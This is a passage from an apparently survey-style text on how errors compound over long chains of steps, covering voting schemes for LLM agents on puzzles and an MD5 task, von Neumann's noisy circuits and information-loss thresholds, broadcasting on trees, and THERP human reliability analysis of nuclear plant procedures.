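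A single perfect run is weak evidence that the system succeeds 98.9% of the time, since a system that succeeds once in twenty attempts would also occasionally produce one. The voting pattern is better evidence because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts.

The experiment tests only execution. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method, the format for the position and the division into steps, and a short program could have solved the puzzle at almost no cost. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the result in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), as "flawless execution of a known plan".

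In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let the models choose how to split a problem. In separate calls, the models proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved all of the five-digit by five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is closer to a real decomposition tree, though there are well-known ways to split a multiplication.

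### How large should a step be?

Meyerson and colleagues argue for the smallest possible steps. If each call makes m moves, two replies agree only when all m moves match, so their cost formula includes a factor of 1/p^(m−1), where p is the probability that a single move is correct. This factor grows exponentially with m. At an error rate of 0.22% per move, it is only 1.02 for ten moves per call, but 9 for a thousand and more than three billion for ten thousand.

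So the formula rules out very large steps, but it doesn't show that single moves are cheapest. With 150 moves per call, there are fewer votes that could go wrong, so a lead of two is enough, and the total cost is about 7% lower than with one move per call. The formula assumes that p stays the same however many moves the model makes in one reply, but Meyerson and colleagues chose single moves because models become less reliable as replies get longer.

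We can include it by letting accuracy depend on the size of the step. Take the log-loss of a step, which is the negative natural logarithm of its accuracy. Log-losses add when accuracies multiply, and for small error rates the log-loss is nearly the error rate itself. Suppose a step of size t has log-loss

at^γ + b

Here a is the loss from a step of size 1, γ determines how fast the loss grows with the step, and b is an overhead that every step incurs whatever its size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the overhead includes reading the position and writing out the new one, which a model that makes all the moves in one reply doesn't have to do. If we split a total amount of work T into n equal steps, the whole chain has log-loss

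L(n) = n[a(T/n)^γ + b] = aT^γ n^(1−γ) + bn

Take γ = 2, T = 100 and a = b = 0.0001. The first term is then 1/n and the second is 0.0001n.

| Steps | Loss from the work | Loss from overhead | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 36.8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 36.8% |

Ten steps and a thousand steps do equally badly, for opposite reasons. To find the best number, we set the derivative of L(n) to zero, which gives (γ − 1)aT^γ n^(−γ) = b, and therefore

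n* = T × [(γ − 1)a/b]^(1/γ)

With the numbers above, n* is 100. Using 50 or 200 steps would still give 97.5%, so a designer needs only rough estimates of a and b.

The best step size, T/n*, doesn't depend on T, so a longer task needs more steps of the same size. The total loss is then proportional to T, and the chance of success decays exponentially with the length of the task, as in the multiplication model. If the task is left undivided, the chance of success decays much faster when γ is above 1. In the example, doubling the work lowers the chance of success from 98.0% to 96.1% if we also double the number of steps, but from 36.8% to 1.8% if we leave the work in one piece.

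When γ is 1, the loss is aT + bn. Splitting leaves the first term unchanged and adds overhead, so the best number of steps is one. When γ is below 1, splitting increases both terms. The exponent γ plays the same role as κ in Hamilton's curves. His κ values were below 1 for every model, which would imply that agents should never split tasks, but pooling unequal tasks can also produce such values. Sinha and colleagues' running sums, where accuracy fell as the text grew, suggest γ is above 1 for at least some long runs.

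The formula also leaves out error checking. If a system can detect a bad step and repeat it, using smaller steps means it repeats less work after each error, so splitting can help even when γ is 1.

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar optimum for written reasoning. Accuracy rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer, and the best length is longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models. The formula for n* agrees with this if a harder problem has a larger T and a more capable model has a smaller a. But if a better model also reduces the overhead b by the same proportion as a, the best number of steps doesn't change.

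### A few hard steps

These formulas assume that every step is equally hard, but difficulty varies in real chains. For the same average accuracy, this variation usually lowers the chance of success only slightly, as with the tree of 364 nodes. A chain of 100 steps with an average accuracy of 99% succeeds 36.6% of the time if all steps are equally accurate, and 34.9% if ten steps are 90% accurate and the rest are always right. The drop is large only when the errors are concentrated in very few steps. If two steps are each right half the time and the rest are always right, the chain succeeds 25% of the time.

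Differences in error rate between steps matter more when we extrapolate to longer chains. As with key tokens in text, the decay in the chance of success depends on whether the number of hard steps grows with the length of the chain, and we can't learn that from an average error rate on short chains.

Hard steps also limit voting. Suppose that one step in the chain of 100 has a 60% error rate and the other 99 share a lower error rate that keeps the average accuracy at 99%. Without voting, the chain succeeds 26.8% of the time. If every wrong reply to the hard step is the same, voting with a lead of three makes the other steps almost perfect but lowers the hard step's accuracy from 40% to 22.9%, and the chain's success rate falls to about the same level. With a lead of ten, the chain succeeds 1.7% of the time. If all steps had been 99% accurate, a lead of three would have raised success to 99.99%.

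In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in practice. They tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row and swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution to Checkers Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. Their prompts, like MAKER's, included a method that always works.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, which voting can easily correct. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few moves once n reached 12. GPT-5.2 had such moves at n = 15. When each call made one move, o4-mini could not reliably get beyond n = 11, even with voting. The hard moves differed between models, so voting among several models might work better than voting among copies of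 one.

The models mostly chose the right move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly. In a long block of identical red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Disks in the Tower of Hanoi have numbers, which makes this kind of slip less likely, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces. These are overhead errors in the formula above, and smaller steps give the model more chances to make them.

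Pushkin and Abbé see a possible limitation of MAKER here, but their voting system didn't discard suspicious replies as MAKER does. They doubt that such a filter would catch errors the model is confident about. But a program that counts the pieces would reject a row with a missing or extra one, just as MAKER's program rejected positions with a missing disk. Their results are strong evidence against relying on voting alone, but much weaker evidence against MAKER.

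### Looking a few moves ahead

LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, uses larger steps only where the model's replies are inconsistent. It first prompts the model several times for the next move alone and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards any prediction that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote that requires a three-vote lead.

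Starting earlier helps because some moves are hard only when they come first. GPT-5.2 got one move at n = 15 right half the time when it started from the position immediately before that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. It also did better at high n when it could make any number of moves per call than when it had to make one at a time.

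The table gives the share of 50 runs that solved Checkers Jumping, with parts of the method removed.

| Version | o4-mini, n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 | GPT-5.2, n = 13 | n = 14 | n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 56% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without looking ahead | 100% | 32% | 28% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Without discarding contradictions | 100% | 64% | 52% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
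| Without the earlier starting point | 96% | 4% | 0% | 72% | 92% | 60% |

With the full method, o4-mini did better at n = 13 than at n = 12, although the n = 13 puzzle is 27 moves longer. Pushkin and Abbé found the same reversal in a version with a third starting point. The reversal makes sense if success depends on which hard positions the model encounters, but no formula based only on the number of steps can produce it.

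LEAD fails when the model is so consistently wrong that all the first replies agree. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 replies will all agree on it 42% of the time, but 70 replies will do so only 3% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of initial replies to 70 when this became a problem for GPT-5.2 at n = 17. LEAD also uses many tokens. For o4-mini at n = 13, a solution took about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves and 460,000 for single moves without voting. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, it took 43.5 million.

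### A hash computed in 196 calls

MAKER's software carried the position from one call to the next. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether a model can do this itself. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a string of 32 characters. MD5 runs 64 rounds of arithmetic on four large numbers and scrambles them so thoroughly that one wrong digit ruins the result. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy the four numbers from one call to the next.

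On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 sessions that produced a result were correct (62%). Pai and Xian point out that 99% accuracy per call would give only 14%, and conclude that the decay predicted by p^n is not a fundamental barrier. But p^n also gives 62% if accuracy per call is 99.75%, an ordinary value, so the experiment shows that the model was more accurate than 99%, not that its errors failed to multiply.

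The 62% also leaves out 71 sessions that never produced a result. The researchers aborted some during development, but others looped or stopped early, which is a failure for anyone who needs the answer. If we count all 105 sessions, 20% succeeded, and the implied accuracy per call is 99.2%. Pai and Xian describe the counts as provisional.

Nearly half of the 71 sessions stopped within the first 24 calls. If sessions had kept failing at that rate, fewer than 4% would have reached the end, but about a third did. Either sessions became less likely to fail as they went on, or some were more likely to fail from the start. The second explanation is plausible, because the figures combine several server configurations and the model was very sensitive to how the server treated its earlier reasoning. When the server removed that reasoning from the context, the model usually failed within the first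 12 to 24 calls. It failed in the same way when the same text appeared as an ordinary message.

MAKER discards all earlier reasoning and still does very well, but each of its prompts contains the exact position and the previous move, so the next call needs nothing else. In the MD5 task, by contrast, the model had to keep track of its own place in the procedure. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round.

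Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which answered each arithmetic question three times and took the majority answer. They report that this copy was highly accurate but give no success rate for whole runs. It typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2^32 from a sum, and the vote usually removed the error. When a run still failed, the cause was nearly always the model that carried the numbers, and correcting all of the arithmetic did not make the run succeed.

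Some of that model's errors occurred at the same place. MD5's rounds come in four groups of sixteen, and in seven long runs the model skipped rounds 40 to 47, the second half of the third group. None of those runs succeeded. A couple of runs also skipped the second half of the second group.

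## Noisy logic circuits and the loss of information with depth

MAKER's language model was unreliable, but an ordinary program counted the votes and made no mistakes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked what happens when the parts that correct errors are as unreliable as the parts that make them. He gave his answer in lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published it in 1956.

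A Boolean circuit is a network of gates joined by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. Each gate combines its input bits into one output bit, for example by taking their AND. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to at most one other gate, so a result that is needed twice has to be computed twice. It has the shape of a decomposition tree, with the final gate at the root and the input bits at the leaves. A noisy gate computes the right bit and then flips it with probability ε, independently of the other gates.

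### A chain of noisy wires

The simplest noisy circuit passes one bit along a chain of d noisy wires, which only copy it. Since a bit has just two values, a second flip undoes the first, and the chain's output is right whenever the number of flips is even. This is the two-state formula from the section on transformers' arithmetic, with a recovery rate c equal to ε. Its solution is

P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2ε)^d) / 2

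With ε = 0.01 and 100 wires, the output is right 57% of the time. The multiplication model gives 37%, the share of runs without any flips. In another 20% of runs, the flips cancel out. As the chain gets longer, accuracy falls towards 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Although the output is correct 57% of the time, it carries only 0.013 bits of information about the input, because nobody can tell which outputs are wrong. If the wires instead failed visibly, so that the bit either arrived intact or went missing, 37% of bits would arrive and the chain would deliver 0.37 bits of information on average. Von Neumann argued that the main problem with accumulated errors is less that the output is wrong than that it becomes unrelated to the input. His example was a memory that keeps sending a pulse around a loop. After enough cycles, nobody can tell from the presence of a pulse whether anyone stored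 one. Gács (1986) concludes that a computer made of unreliable parts must actively maintain any information it stores, even temporarily.

Flips cancel this often only because a wire can carry just two values. If the wires carried decimal digits and an error were equally likely to change a digit to any of the other nine, c would be only ε/9. After 100 wires, the digit would be right 39% of the time, much closer to the multiplication model, and accuracy would level off at 10%.

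### Voting with gates that fail

If a circuit ends in a single noisy gate, its output is wrong at least a fraction ε of the time, however good the rest of the circuit is. Von Neumann wanted to keep the error close to that minimum at any depth. He used a majority gate, which takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share.

Suppose that all three inputs should carry the same bit, and that each is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. The gate then flips its own output with probability ε, so the new error probability is

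q' = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³)

With ε = 0.01, inputs that are wrong 20% of the time give outputs that are wrong 11.2% of the time. Further layers of voting reduce the error rate to 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.07%, and it settles at 1.03%. If the inputs are perfect, the error rate rises to the same level and stays there. The table compares this with a chain of single wires.

| Layers | No flips in a chain (p^n) | Chain of single wires is right | Majority voting is right |
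|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 98.97% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 98.97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 98.97% |

*(ε = 0.01 throughout, with perfect inputs.)*

The method works only if ε is below 1/6. To see why, consider inputs that are barely better than a coin toss, with an error probability of 1/2 − a for some small a. A perfect majority vote increases the advantage a to 1.5a, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage therefore grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which means ε < 1/6. In that case, any advantage grows or shrinks until the error reaches

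q₀ = ½ [1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))]

This level is 5.9% for ε = 0.05, 14.6% for ε = 0.10 and 31.1% for ε = 0.15. When ε is 1/6 or more, each layer reduces the advantage, and the output approaches a coin toss even if the inputs are perfect.

### The cost in gates

Majority voting needs inputs that err independently, so von Neumann fed each gate from three separate copies of the circuit before it. Ten layers of voting then require 29,524 gates, and a hundred layers require about 2.6 × 10^47.

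The 1.03% figure also applies only to a circuit that preserves a bit. The inputs to a gate that computes something are usually supposed to differ, so a single wrong input can make its output wrong. In the worst case, its error probability is ε + 3q. Von Neumann alternated computing layers with layers that take a majority vote, and proved that the error stays bounded if ε is below 0.73%. For example, gates with an error rate of 0.41% keep the error at 2%.

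At ε = 0.01, this proof requires at least two layers of voting after each layer of computation. Two layers keep the error below about 4.2%, but they require nine copies at each step instead of three. Even with three copies, a calculation with 160 consecutive steps needs about 2 × 10^76 times as many gates. Von Neumann said this was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe and called the method impractical.

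His second method, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. If at least 93% of the wires carry a 1, the bundle represents a 1, and if at most 7% do, it represents a 0. Anything in between is a malfunction. N gates carry out each operation in parallel. Two more layers of N gates then combine output wires in random pairs, which pushes the share of 1s back towards 0% or 100%. With the type of gate he chose, this works if ε is below 1.07%.

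At ε = 0.005, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires fails about 3% of the time, and one on bundles of 10,000 wires fails about three times in ten billion. These are an editor's recalculations of von Neumann's figures, which were slightly lower. Making failures a thousand times rarer takes about 3,500 more wires per bundle, so the required bundle size grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, as does the vote lead required in MAKER.

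A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. With bundles of N wires, 3N gates replace each original gate, so this computer would need 42,000 gates for each original one. Von Neumann thought this was beyond the technology of 1952, though perhaps not beyond a nervous system. He estimated that a brain with 10^13 working parts would need bundles of 28,000 to go 10,000 years between serious errors, and bundles of 23,000 to go six months.

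### When the gates don't fail independently

Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant, independent error rate unrealistic. A gate may fail more often on some inputs than on others, its error rate may change over time, and no two gates are exactly alike. He did not attempt the calculation without this assumption.

Multiplexing also needs the errors within a bundle to stay randomly distributed, which is why it keeps shuffling the wires. Suppose a loop of one gate fires at every other moment and stores a bit by whether those moments are even or odd. If the gate fails to fire when it should, the loop switches from one to the other and stays that way until its next error. Without shuffling, a bundle of such loops would be no more reliable than a single loop, because each would preserve its own errors.

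Faults with a common cause do more damage than independent ones. Suppose each layer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a power dip that flips every gate in it. The voters then all output the wrong bit until another dip flips it back, so the whole construction behaves like a single noisy wire with ε = 0.001. After 1,000 layers, its output is correct only about 57% of the time, even though voting still keeps the errors of individual gates under control.

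### How much information gets through

The limit of 1/6 comes from one construction, so a better design might tolerate more noise. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, proved that formulas have a noise limit below 50% whatever gates they use and however those gates are connected. He couldn't assume that noise always does harm, because a formula that works with noisy gates may not work with perfect ones.

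His proof measures how much information about an input reaches the output. A gate that flips its output with probability ε is equivalent to one that outputs a fair coin toss with probability 2ε and the correct value otherwise. A coin toss carries no information, so at most a fraction 1 − 2ε of the information gets through the gate. Formulas of k-input gates therefore can't compute arbitrarily complex functions reliably if ε is (k − 1)/(2k) or more. This limit is 1/4 for two-input gates and 1/3 for three-input gates. The three-input limit is twice the 1/6 that majority voting can tolerate.

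Communication has no such limit. People can still exchange messages with very few errors over a line that flips 40% of the bits, though slowly. Pippenger explains that communication theory assumes the sender and receiver can do unlimited computation without errors, whereas in a noisy circuit the gates that encode and decode also fail. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) considers a receiver built entirely from noisy gates, including those for control and bookkeeping, and derives a limit that depends on how many gates each received bit must pass through.

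Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, found the exact rate of loss. A noisy gate passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information, and some very weak signals come arbitrarily close to this limit. For the chain of 100 wires with ε = 0.01, Pippenger's factor gives an upper bound of 0.13 bits on the information that gets through, the squared factor gives an upper bound of 0.018 bits, and the actual amount is 0.013 bits.

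In a larger circuit, information about an input can reach the output by many paths. Evans and Schulman showed that the total is at most the sum, over all paths, of (1 − 2ε)² raised to the number of gates on the path. Each layer of k-input gates, counting back from the output, multiplies the number of paths by at most k and each path's term in the sum by (1 − 2ε)². If k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, these sums add up to at most one bit over all n inputs, so at least one input contributes no more than 1/n of a bit. A circuit for a function that depends on 100 inputs then can't be guaranteed to be more than about 56% accurate, and this limit approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows.

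This limit applies to all circuits. Pippenger's proof covered only formulas, because it requires the branches that meet at a gate to err independently, which may not hold when branches share gates. Tomás Feder first extended the result to circuits, and Evans and Schulman later tightened it.

Below the limit, reliable circuits built from noisy gates have to be deeper than perfect ones. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) restates the bound that, for functions of very many inputs, the minimum depth rises by a factor of at least log k / log(k(1 − 2ε)²). The increase is at least 6% for two-input gates (k = 2) with ε = 0.01, and at least 68% for three-input gates (k = 3) with ε = 0.10.

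Noisy circuits may need many more extra layers than Pippenger's lower bound requires. He also estimated the fraction of layers that von Neumann's method must devote to voting when the error rate is very low. At one error in a million, this estimate is about one layer in six, while the lower bound is only about two in a million. He left open which was closer to the true minimum.

Sun also covers gates that turn a 0 into a 1 at a different rate from a 1 into a 0. A gate that never turns a 0 into a 1 but turns 2% of 1s into 0s can pass on up to 98% of the information, while a gate that makes each error 1% of the time can pass on at most 96%. One-sided errors destroy less information because a 1 at the output is always correct.

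Error correction also depends on discarding information. A majority gate takes in three bits and outputs one, so it loses the record of which input was wrong. Reversible circuits can't do this, because their inputs must be recoverable from their outputs. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* proves that if every bit flips with probability p at each step, the total information shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2p)² per step. At p = 0.01, a thousand bits of information shrink to less than one bit after 171 steps, so the size of a useful noisy reversible circuit must grow exponentially with its depth.

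In 2026, mathematicians settled a related question about a single layer of noise. Suppose we summarise a string of random bits in one bit and then want to learn about that summary from a noisy copy of the string. Courtade and Kumar conjectured that no summary does better than simply choosing one bit of the string. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) proves this. *On the most informative Boolean function under noise* (2026) contains another proof and reports that several groups announced theirs within days of each other in September, and that OpenAI released two more in October. At a flip rate of 1%, the noisy copy reveals at most 0.92 bits about the summary, compared with the 0.96 that the squared factor allows. The result concerns noisy channels, so it doesn't change the limits on noisy gates.

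### Exact thresholds for formulas

For formulas, the highest tolerable error rate is known exactly for many types of gate. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, credits Hajek and Weller with proving that it is 1/6 for three-input gates, so no other three-input gate improves on the majority gate. For any odd number of inputs k, Evans and Schulman found the threshold to be

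β = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The threshold for two-input gates took longer to find, partly because two inputs have no majority when they disagree. Evans and Pippenger showed that formulas made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, can compute any function if ε is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.86%. Unger proved that formulas can't do so at or above that rate, even with all 16 types of two-input gate.

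This was hard to prove because a single gate can strengthen a signal even when the noise is above the threshold. In one of Unger's examples, changing an input of the formula shifts the chance of a 0 by 10 percentage points on both wires entering an OR gate. The gate has an error rate of 10%, but the shift at its output is 12.8 points. The shift grows because each incoming wire carries a 0 about 80% of the time. The outgoing wire carries a 0 only about 61% of the time, which is less favorable for the next OR gate. Unger therefore had to track both the size of the shift and the chance of a 0 to prove that the signal weakens in the long run.

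| Inputs per gate | Formulas can compute any function below | Circuits can't at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Every formula is a circuit, so circuits can also compute any function at error rates below those in the middle column. These results don't settle what happens at rates between the two columns, where reusing a gate's output might help. Unger conjectured that reuse doesn't help with two-input gates, and that 8.86% is also the threshold for circuits built from them.

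Both columns approach 50% as gates get more inputs. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) calls the circuit limit asymptotically tight in this sense. But according to the formulas in *Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion* (2022), the formula threshold stays about 25% further from 50% than the circuit limit does.

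A single average error rate can mislead when some gates are noisier than others. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) considers formulas made of AND gates and XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. If the AND gates fail more than 1/6 of the time, the formulas can reliably compute only functions of a limited number of inputs, even if the XOR gates almost never fail.

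Circuits whose wires carry more than two values can tolerate more noise. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) shows that with q values per wire, the tolerable error rate approaches (q − 1)/q as gates get more inputs. For decimal digits, the limit is 90%, because the correct digit can win a vote with slightly more than 10% of the votes if the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) derives new limits for these circuits on how much the output can depend on at least one of the inputs.

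### Broadcasting over trees and graphs

Information can also spread outwards from the root of a tree. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (2026) describes the standard model, in which the root holds a random bit and every node passes its bit to two children. Each child copies the bit wrongly with probability ε. The task is to guess the root's bit from the bits at the leaves.

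A tree of depth ℓ has 2^ℓ leaves, and when ℓ is large, each leaf matches the root only slightly more often than chance. How much information the leaves together carry about the root depends on 2(1 − 2ε)², the same quantity that limits circuits of two-input gates. If it is above 1, which means ε is below 14.6%, some information remains however deep the tree is. If it is below 1, the information shrinks toward zero as depth increases. For example, at ε = 0.2 and depth 20, more than a million leaves together carry at most 0.0014 bits about the root.

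This boundary is the Kesten–Stigum criterion, which is exact for bits on regular trees (*Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet*, 2026). So when ε is between 8.86% and 14.6%, a reader that makes no errors can learn something about the root from the leaves at any depth, although formulas of equally noisy two-input gates can't compute every function. The broadcast differs from the formulas in that only the copying is noisy.

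Even when information survives, no method can recover the root's bit from the leaves with certainty, because an error near the root affects a large share of them. Kardas, Shneer and Wachtel (2026), in *Broadcasting on Random Trees*, study a harder version of the problem, in which an observer sees the bits at all nodes of a random tree but doesn't know which node is the root. For a broad class of such trees, they prove that guessing the root's bit by majority vote fails with probability at most proportional to the copying error rate.

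With more than two values, information can survive beyond the Kesten–Stigum criterion, but it is harder to extract. Counting the leaves that hold each value no longer helps. Huang and Mossel (2025) proved in *Optimal Low degree hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* that polynomials in the leaf values also fail unless their degree grows at least as a power of the number of leaves. Belief propagation, which works back up the tree and updates the probabilities at each node, still gives the best possible guess. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026) gives exact thresholds for a model in which one noisy step sets several children together, so their errors can be correlated.

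Trees preserve a bit inefficiently, because the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, studied networks in which nodes combine several noisy inputs from the previous layer and can share those inputs with other nodes. If each node takes the majority of three randomly chosen inputs, the argument about a small advantage again gives a threshold of 1/6, although here the wires are noisy and the gates are perfect. Below the threshold, the number of nodes a layer needs to preserve the bit grows only with the logarithm of its depth.

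Those nodes share ancestors, so their errors are not independent, but the bit still survives. Makur and colleagues also constructed networks that preserve a bit at any error rate below 50%. Each node in these networks has a limited number of connections, chosen so that any small group of nodes connects to many different nodes in the neighbouring layer. The layers again grow only with the logarithm of the depth, so preserving a bit doesn't require the fully separate copies that made the circuits in von Neumann's first method so large.

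## Human errors in nuclear plant procedures

Nuclear plants also rely on unreliable components, many of them people, to check one another. Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at the tasks in a plant's procedures. The results go into a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a plant will have a serious accident and what is likely to cause it.

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It comes from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, where Alan Swain and his colleagues collected data on human performance in weapons assembly. Swain (1963) described an early version that extended a colleague's work on errors in industrial production. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later paid for a manual on using the method in power plants. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power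 Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) came out as a draft, and the final edition followed in 1983. Its tables list the per-step error rate, called the human error probability, for many kinds of task, such as reading a dial or following a written step.

### Working through a small leak

In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) apply the method to an accident in which cooling water leaks slowly from the reactor. Their example starts about an hour into the accident and assumes the crew has diagnosed it correctly. The analyst visits the plant and questions an operator to learn the procedure almost well enough to carry it out. The analyst then splits the procedure into tasks and lists the errors people are likely to make in each.

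For some of the work outside the control room, a senior operator has to give the order and a junior operator then has to do three jobs on different levels of the plant. The analyst draws this as an event tree, in which each task branches into success on the left and failure on the right. Because any failure here counts as a failure of the whole sequence, the analyst calculates the probability of overall success by multiplying the success probabilities down the left-hand side.

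| Task | Handbook error rate | With stress and protective clothing | With a colleague's reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior operator orders the work | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Junior operator checks a valve in a stairwell | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| He opens or checks the valves for the pump rooms | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| He isolates the pump rooms | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| **Chance that all four get done** | 96.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% |

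Bell and Swain double all four error rates because an emergency is stressful. They double the last three again because the junior operator has to wear hot, uncomfortable protective clothing. Finally, they roughly halve the senior operator's error rate because somebody may remind him to give the order.

Each probability in the tree is conditional on success in the earlier tasks, so by the chain rule they can be multiplied even if the tasks aren't independent. But the result depends on what counts as a task. The job at the pump rooms involves ten valves. Operators said they think of the work on each level as a single task, so Bell and Swain assign one chance of forgetting it. If the operator could forget each valve separately, with a 4% chance for each, he would remember all ten only 66% of the time.

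The error rates are rough. Most of the Handbook's figures are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and their ranges are based on judgement. In the example, each 4% figure has a range of 0.8% to 20%. The chance that everything gets done is about 50% if all four error rates are at the top of their ranges and 97% if all four are at the bottom.

### Harmless errors, alarms and a better graph

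Bell and Swain list 27 possible errors in the tasks assigned to the control-room operators. The engineers who analyse the plant's systems judge that nine of these would make the system fail and 16 would be inconsequential. They set aside the other two for separate study because these errors involve the emergency cooling that operators mishandled in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

Multiplying the nine relevant success rates gives a 91.8% probability of success, so the probability of failure is 8.2%. If the 16 inconsequential errors also counted as failures, that probability would be about 13.9%.

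The analyst then accounts for recovery from errors. The crew must watch the level in a water tank and switch to another supply when it runs low. If they forget, an alarm may remind them. The Handbook gives a 5% chance of missing one particular alarm when ten are sounding, so the crew would recover from nearly all such lapses. But forgetting the tank contributes only about one percentage point to the total failure probability, so the alarm lowers that total only to 7.3%.

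Bell and Swain leave most kinds of recovery until this stage to save work. Recovery can only reduce the estimated failure probability, so if a sequence of events already poses little risk without it, the analyst can stop there.

Misreading a pressure chart and misreading a graph of safe pressures and temperatures contribute most to the failure probability. Replacing the chart with a digital display and redrawing the graph would together reduce that probability from 7.3% to 4.2%. This kind of comparison only requires the relative sizes of the error rates to be right.

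### When every check has to fail

An error gets past several checkers only if all of them miss it, so the analyst multiplies their failure rates instead of success rates. Wrongly assuming that the checkers fail independently distorts the estimate far more than assuming independence in a chain of tasks that must all succeed.

If two people each err 1% of the time, a task that needs both to succeed will succeed 98.0% of the time when their errors are independent and 99% of the time when their errors always coincide. If an accident happens only when both fail, its chance rises from 0.01% with independent errors to 1% with errors that always coincide, a hundredfold increase.

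THERP has five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the probability that the second person fails when the two are independent.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | With N = 1% | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
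| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

In the formulas, the second person at low dependence repeats the first person's failure one time in 20 and otherwise acts independently. The share of repeats is one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. Making the second person more careful therefore has a limited effect, because at high dependence even someone who never errs independently will miss half of the first person's errors.

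The control room error rates already include a second operator. Bell and Swain assume high dependence between the two operators, because the second spends most of his time on the telephone directing the junior operator and will largely trust his colleague at the panels. They expect him to catch about half of his colleague's errors. The nine relevant errors would give a failure probability of 15.3% without him, and they give 8.2% with him. If he were fully independent, it would be 0.5%. Assuming independence would therefore have understated the crew's failure probability by a factor of about 17, even with the same individual error rates.

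A third checker makes the difference larger. Three people with 1% error rates all fail once in a million times if they are independent, but about once in 400 times if each depends highly on the one before.

Failures also coincide when some crews are worse than others, just as a model's errors cluster on hard questions. If one crew in ten fails at 10% of tasks and the others never fail, the average failure rate is 1%. The chance that a random crew fails at two given tasks is then one in 1,000, compared with one in 10,000 if failures were independent. Given the first failure, the chance of the second is 10%, which lies between THERP's low and moderate levels of dependence.

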